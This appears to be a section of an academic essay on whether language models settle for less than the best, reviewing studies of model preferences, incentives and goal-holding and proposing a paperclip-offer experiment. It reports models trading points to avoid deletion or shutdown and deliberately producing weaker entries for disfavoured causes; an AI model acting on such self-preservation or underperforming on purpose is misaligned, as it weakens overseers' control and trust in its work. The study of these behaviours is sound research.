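Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained to predict text and then trained further on how to respond. When a model gets less than the best result, it may have been unable to do better, it may have followed a habit from training regardless of what the alternatives were worth, or it may have recognized a better option and passed it up. Everything a model does comes from its training in some sense, so it is more useful to ask whether its behaviour depends on how good it takes the alternatives to be.

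Before anyone can ask whether a model falls short of its own maximum, it needs a ranking of its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked the models which of two they would prefer. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the following formula matched the answers as closely as possible:

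P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of one half, the model should pick x 84% of the time.

The formula was more accurate for larger models than for smaller ones at predicting answers that the researchers had held back. Circular preferences also became rarer as models got larger, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes.

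This is evidence about how models rank outcomes, but it doesn't show whether they maximize. A satisficer that counts every paperclip would rank 15 paperclips above 12 if asked, just as a maximizer would. So a model could fit the formula perfectly and still choose an outcome it ranks lower when it had to act.

Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum if it could save only one. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. The largest models' remaining choices, up to 40%, had a lower fitted utility. But the fitted utilities are estimates based on differently worded questions, and a model may not think of a painting that it would have ranked first in a direct comparison. The test therefore can't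 show whether a model declined the best option or failed to think of it.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the rankings are as orderly as they seem. They took 100 statements of the same kind and wrote six variations of each, three that made the outcome less attractive and three that made it more attractive. They then compared each of the seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model's rankings are orderly, it should prefer a more attractive version to a given statement at least as often as it prefers a less attractive version to that statement.

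On average, only 59.5% of the ladders, each measured against one other statement, passed this test without a reversal. Coherence didn't rise steadily with size. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best result in the study, 80.1%.

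The test is strict, because one extra answer the wrong way out of 20 can fail a whole ladder. Most ladders still showed a clear upward trend, so the study doesn't show that models have no preferences. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time, so the failures aren't due to confusion about which step is better.

The reversals look more like inconsistency than satisficing. A model that found both statements good enough might pick between them at random, and would then choose each about half the time. Ajayi and colleagues found that models usually committed firmly to one of the two, and then committed just as firmly to an answer that didn't fit the first. This inconsistency also makes it harder to say what a model's maximum is, and so harder to say when the model has chosen less.

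### Offering a model what it prefers

If a fitted utility function describes a model's preferences, the model should work harder for outcomes that the function ranks higher. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and the functions predicted 94% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, supposedly for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which was one the model ranked highly in one version of the prompt and one it ranked low in the other. A panel of other language models judged which entry was better without being told the prize.

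| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked prize vs. low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Explicit appeal for effort vs. no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer" (or translator, etc.) vs. "You are a skilled writer" | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize vs. no prize mentioned | 40.5% |

The result for preferred prizes can't be distinguished from chance. Zhou and Ackerman checked several possible explanations. Prizes far apart on a model's ranking made no more difference than prizes close together. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays didn't help either.

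The models could have raised their chances of winning prizes they ranked highly, but did not. Their entries for those prizes were no better than their ordinary entries, and an appeal for effort had produced better ones. Two equally good entries would not be enough to show this, because a maximizer might be expected to do its best for any prize it valued at all.

At face value, the models chose less than the best on a large scale, because they could have produced better work and it would have made the preferred outcome more likely. A simpler explanation is that the fitted function doesn't guide their writing, or that they gave no weight to a sponsor who plainly didn't exist. In either case, the function is the wrong standard for judging what they wrote. The ordinary quality of their work then looks like a default from training, which they raise when asked. Nothing suggests that they compared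 their drafts with a standard and stopped when one was good enough.

The models did produce worse work when the prize would go to a harmful cause. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, and they excluded outright refusals. The remaining entries lost more often than they won against entries written with no prize mentioned, and the summaries of grant proposals won only 29.9% of the time. The models could probably have done better, because they did so on the same tasks when no harmful cause was at stake. Training may have disposed them to hold back. But a model that holds back to avoid helping a harmful cause has a competing reason, whereas a satisficer would hold back because the entry was already good enough. Holding back for a competing reason would be motivated submaximization in Tucker's sense, and perhaps no shortfall at all by the model's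 own standards.

### Points against penalties

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told eight models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to maximize their points. They told the models to expect as many points as the number they chose, so 3 would score highest. In one version, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or less computing power, on a scale from 0 to 10. In another version, without a penalty, choosing 2 earned the model free time. Each model answered 50 times at every level.

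Mikaelson and colleagues tested 48 combinations of a model and a penalty or reward. They found a coherent trade-off in five, a weak one in 17 and none in 26. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, stopped choosing 3 when the level of deletion passed about 4.5. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point at any level of deletion above zero, but its choices didn't change with the severity of a shutdown.

These models could clearly tell that 3 is more than 2, so when they took fewer points, they knowingly did worse on the function the experimenters had assigned. They may not have done worse on a function of their own. A model that dislikes deletion more than it likes an extra point gets what it prefers by choosing 2, like the chess player who loses on purpose.

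Mikaelson and colleagues treat the absence of trade-offs as a sign that a model lacks stable preferences. It could also result from their instruction to maximize points, since a perfect maximizer would choose 3 whatever the penalty. To test whether models avoid deletion only to earn points later, they told the models that this was the final round. The changes in behaviour didn't consistently fit that explanation. The results may reflect how training has shaped each model's response to words such as "deletion", which would explain why the same model treats deletion and shutdown so differently.

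### Holding a target

Some tasks reward an agent for having enough of something and penalize it for having more. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave such tasks to two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Both models mostly succeeded at the simplest task, which was to keep a number close to a target for 100 turns while random changes pushed it up and down. They could add to the number or wait for it to fall.

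The models often failed when they had to keep two numbers near their targets. In one run, GPT-4o mini had both numbers within ten units of their targets at turn 41. It then kept adding to one that was already too high, and by turn 100 that number was 227 units over. In another run, it repeatedly increased the amount it added by five and finished nearly 11,000 units over.

Another task gave the model ten units per turn to divide between two stores, with a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided the units fairly evenly, but by turn 11 it was putting all ten into the first store. It ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the task's formulas, its last ten units added about one point to its score, while the penalty for imbalance subtracted 460.

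The models weren't maximizing the rewards they were shown, because the best policy on those rewards was to stay near the targets or keep the stores balanced. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the behavior to a runaway maximizer, and the logs do look like one, but the run that ended 11,000 units over was one of the least successful by the designers' function. A run that held its target was doing close to the best it could. So no model in the experiment settled for less than the best and then turned into a maximizer.

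The study shows that a model can handle a task well for dozens of turns and then stop doing so. Inability explains this only partly, at best, since the models had managed both numbers earlier in the same runs. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start copying its own recent answers, or fall back on an assumption that more is better. Only the second explanation would support the view that training pushes models towards maximizing. The study covers ten runs per model and task and doesn't report how often each failure occurred, so it can't establish how common the problem is, let alone whether current models have it.

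### A test with nothing hidden

None of these experiments was designed to test whether a general agent must be able to choose less than the best, and each leaves unanswered a question that such a test would have to answer. A better test could use the method of Caplin and colleagues. An AI agent would have to accept one of 20 offers of paperclips, all of which cost the same, arrive at the same time and carry no risk. It would open the offers one by one, see the number of paperclips in plain figures, and mark the offer it would take if the search ended then.

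The researchers would have to establish three things before they counted any choice as sub-maximal:

1. **The better offer is within reach.** In separate trials, the researchers tell the agent to get as many paperclips as possible. Only agents that nearly always find the largest offer go on to the main trials. Their remaining errors provide a baseline.
2. **The agent knows about it.** A choice counts only if the agent opened a larger offer and can correctly say afterwards which was larger.
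3. **The utility function is fixed in advance.** The researchers state whether they are using a function stored in the agent, one they have assigned, or one inferred from its answers.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If the researchers infer the function from what the agent takes, a satisficer will seem indifferent among all satisfactory offers, as in Rubinstein and Salant's result. So they should ask the agent which of two offers is better, not which it will accept. But Zhou and Ackerman's experiment shows that a model's stated ranking may not affect its work. The researchers should also check that the agent will make some effort to move from a very poor offer to a decent one, because if it won't, it probably doesn't care about paperclips.

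An instruction to get "at least 9" would spoil the test, because an agent that stops at 9 would then have done everything asked of it. The researchers could instead mention that earlier buyers got 9, or 12, and see whether the agent's standard moves. They could also change the order of the offers, make it free or costly to open them, and offer to swap the agent's final choice for a larger one. Different kinds of agent would respond in different ways:

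| Kind of agent | Order of offers changes | Looking becomes free | Earlier buyers got more | Free swap for a larger offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer that ignores effort | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice | Already has the largest |
| Maximizer that saves effort | May choose differently | Finds the largest | Little change | Accepts |
| Satisficer | Takes the first that passes | May still stop early | May hold out for more | May refuse |
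| Agent that misjudges offers | May choose differently | May still miss the largest | Little change | Accepts once it sees the difference |
| Agent with a habit of taking the first offer | Takes whatever is first | Same habit | Same habit | Depends on the habit |

In *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) derives two predictions for shoppers that would also help test AI systems. A satisficer should choose the last option it opened unless it has looked at all of them, and the value of the best option so far should predict whether it keeps looking. Changing the order of the options is worthwhile even if nobody suspects satisficing, because Salant proved that any choice rule simpler than utility maximization is sensitive to how the options are presented.

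The swap is the most informative part, because an agent that is only saving effort has no reason to refuse 15 paperclips in place of 12 when it can see both numbers and the exchange takes no effort. If the agent being tested often refuses, although it calls 15 better and would have exchanged 5 for 12, its behaviour is hard to explain except as contentment with 12. A critic could still propose that it values keeping its word or dislikes changing its mind. The researchers could partly answer this objection by presenting both offers together from the start, as Schmidtz did with the two bids for a house.

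### Which results would count

If a general agent knowingly turned down the larger offer much more often than its baseline error rate, this would show that such an agent can choose less than the best outcome. Finding no such refusals would be weaker evidence, because an agent that rarely takes less might not do so in a few hundred trials, and it might act differently in other kinds of situations.

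To test whether contentment lasts, the researchers would extend the runs from one choice to several hundred, since the failures in *BioBlue* sometimes appeared only after at least 40 turns. They could also let some agents rewrite their own instructions between choices. If the share of large offers rose steadily towards 100% and the agents' stated standards rose with it, that would support the view that satisficers turn into maximizers. A drift towards repeating the same answer regardless of its value would not support that view.

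Comparing agents of rising generality is difficult because larger models differ from smaller ones in their training as well as their size. Developers often train small models to imitate large ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this could explain why a smaller model was more coherent than a larger one. Researchers would need families of models with the same training, and a measure of generality based on tasks unrelated to paperclips. If the more general agents more often chose less than the best outcome, that would be some evidence that generality requires the ability to do so, but not proof. If they did so less often, the necessity claim could still be true, because an agent may have an ability that it rarely uses.

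Testing the necessity claim therefore requires an experiment that removes an agent's ability to choose less than the best. Researchers could give a capable agent a final step that makes it always take the option it has ranked highest. For a language model, this could mean writing ten answers, scoring each one and submitting the top-scoring one. They would then compare how well the agent does with and without this step on as wide a range of tasks as possible.

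If the agent remained just as competent, that would count strongly against the necessity claim. If the step ruined every kind of agent that researchers tried, across many tasks and even with plenty of time to compute, that would be the first experimental evidence for the claim. The researchers would also need to rule out ordinary explanations for the damage. For example, a model that picks its highest-scoring answer may do worse because its scores are wrong.

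Even a good result with a language model would not settle the question, because the model could still write ten poor answers on purpose. The final step only stops it from submitting an answer it scored below another. An agent whose program chooses every action by the same explicit rule would avoid this problem, but nobody has yet built one as general as the best language models.
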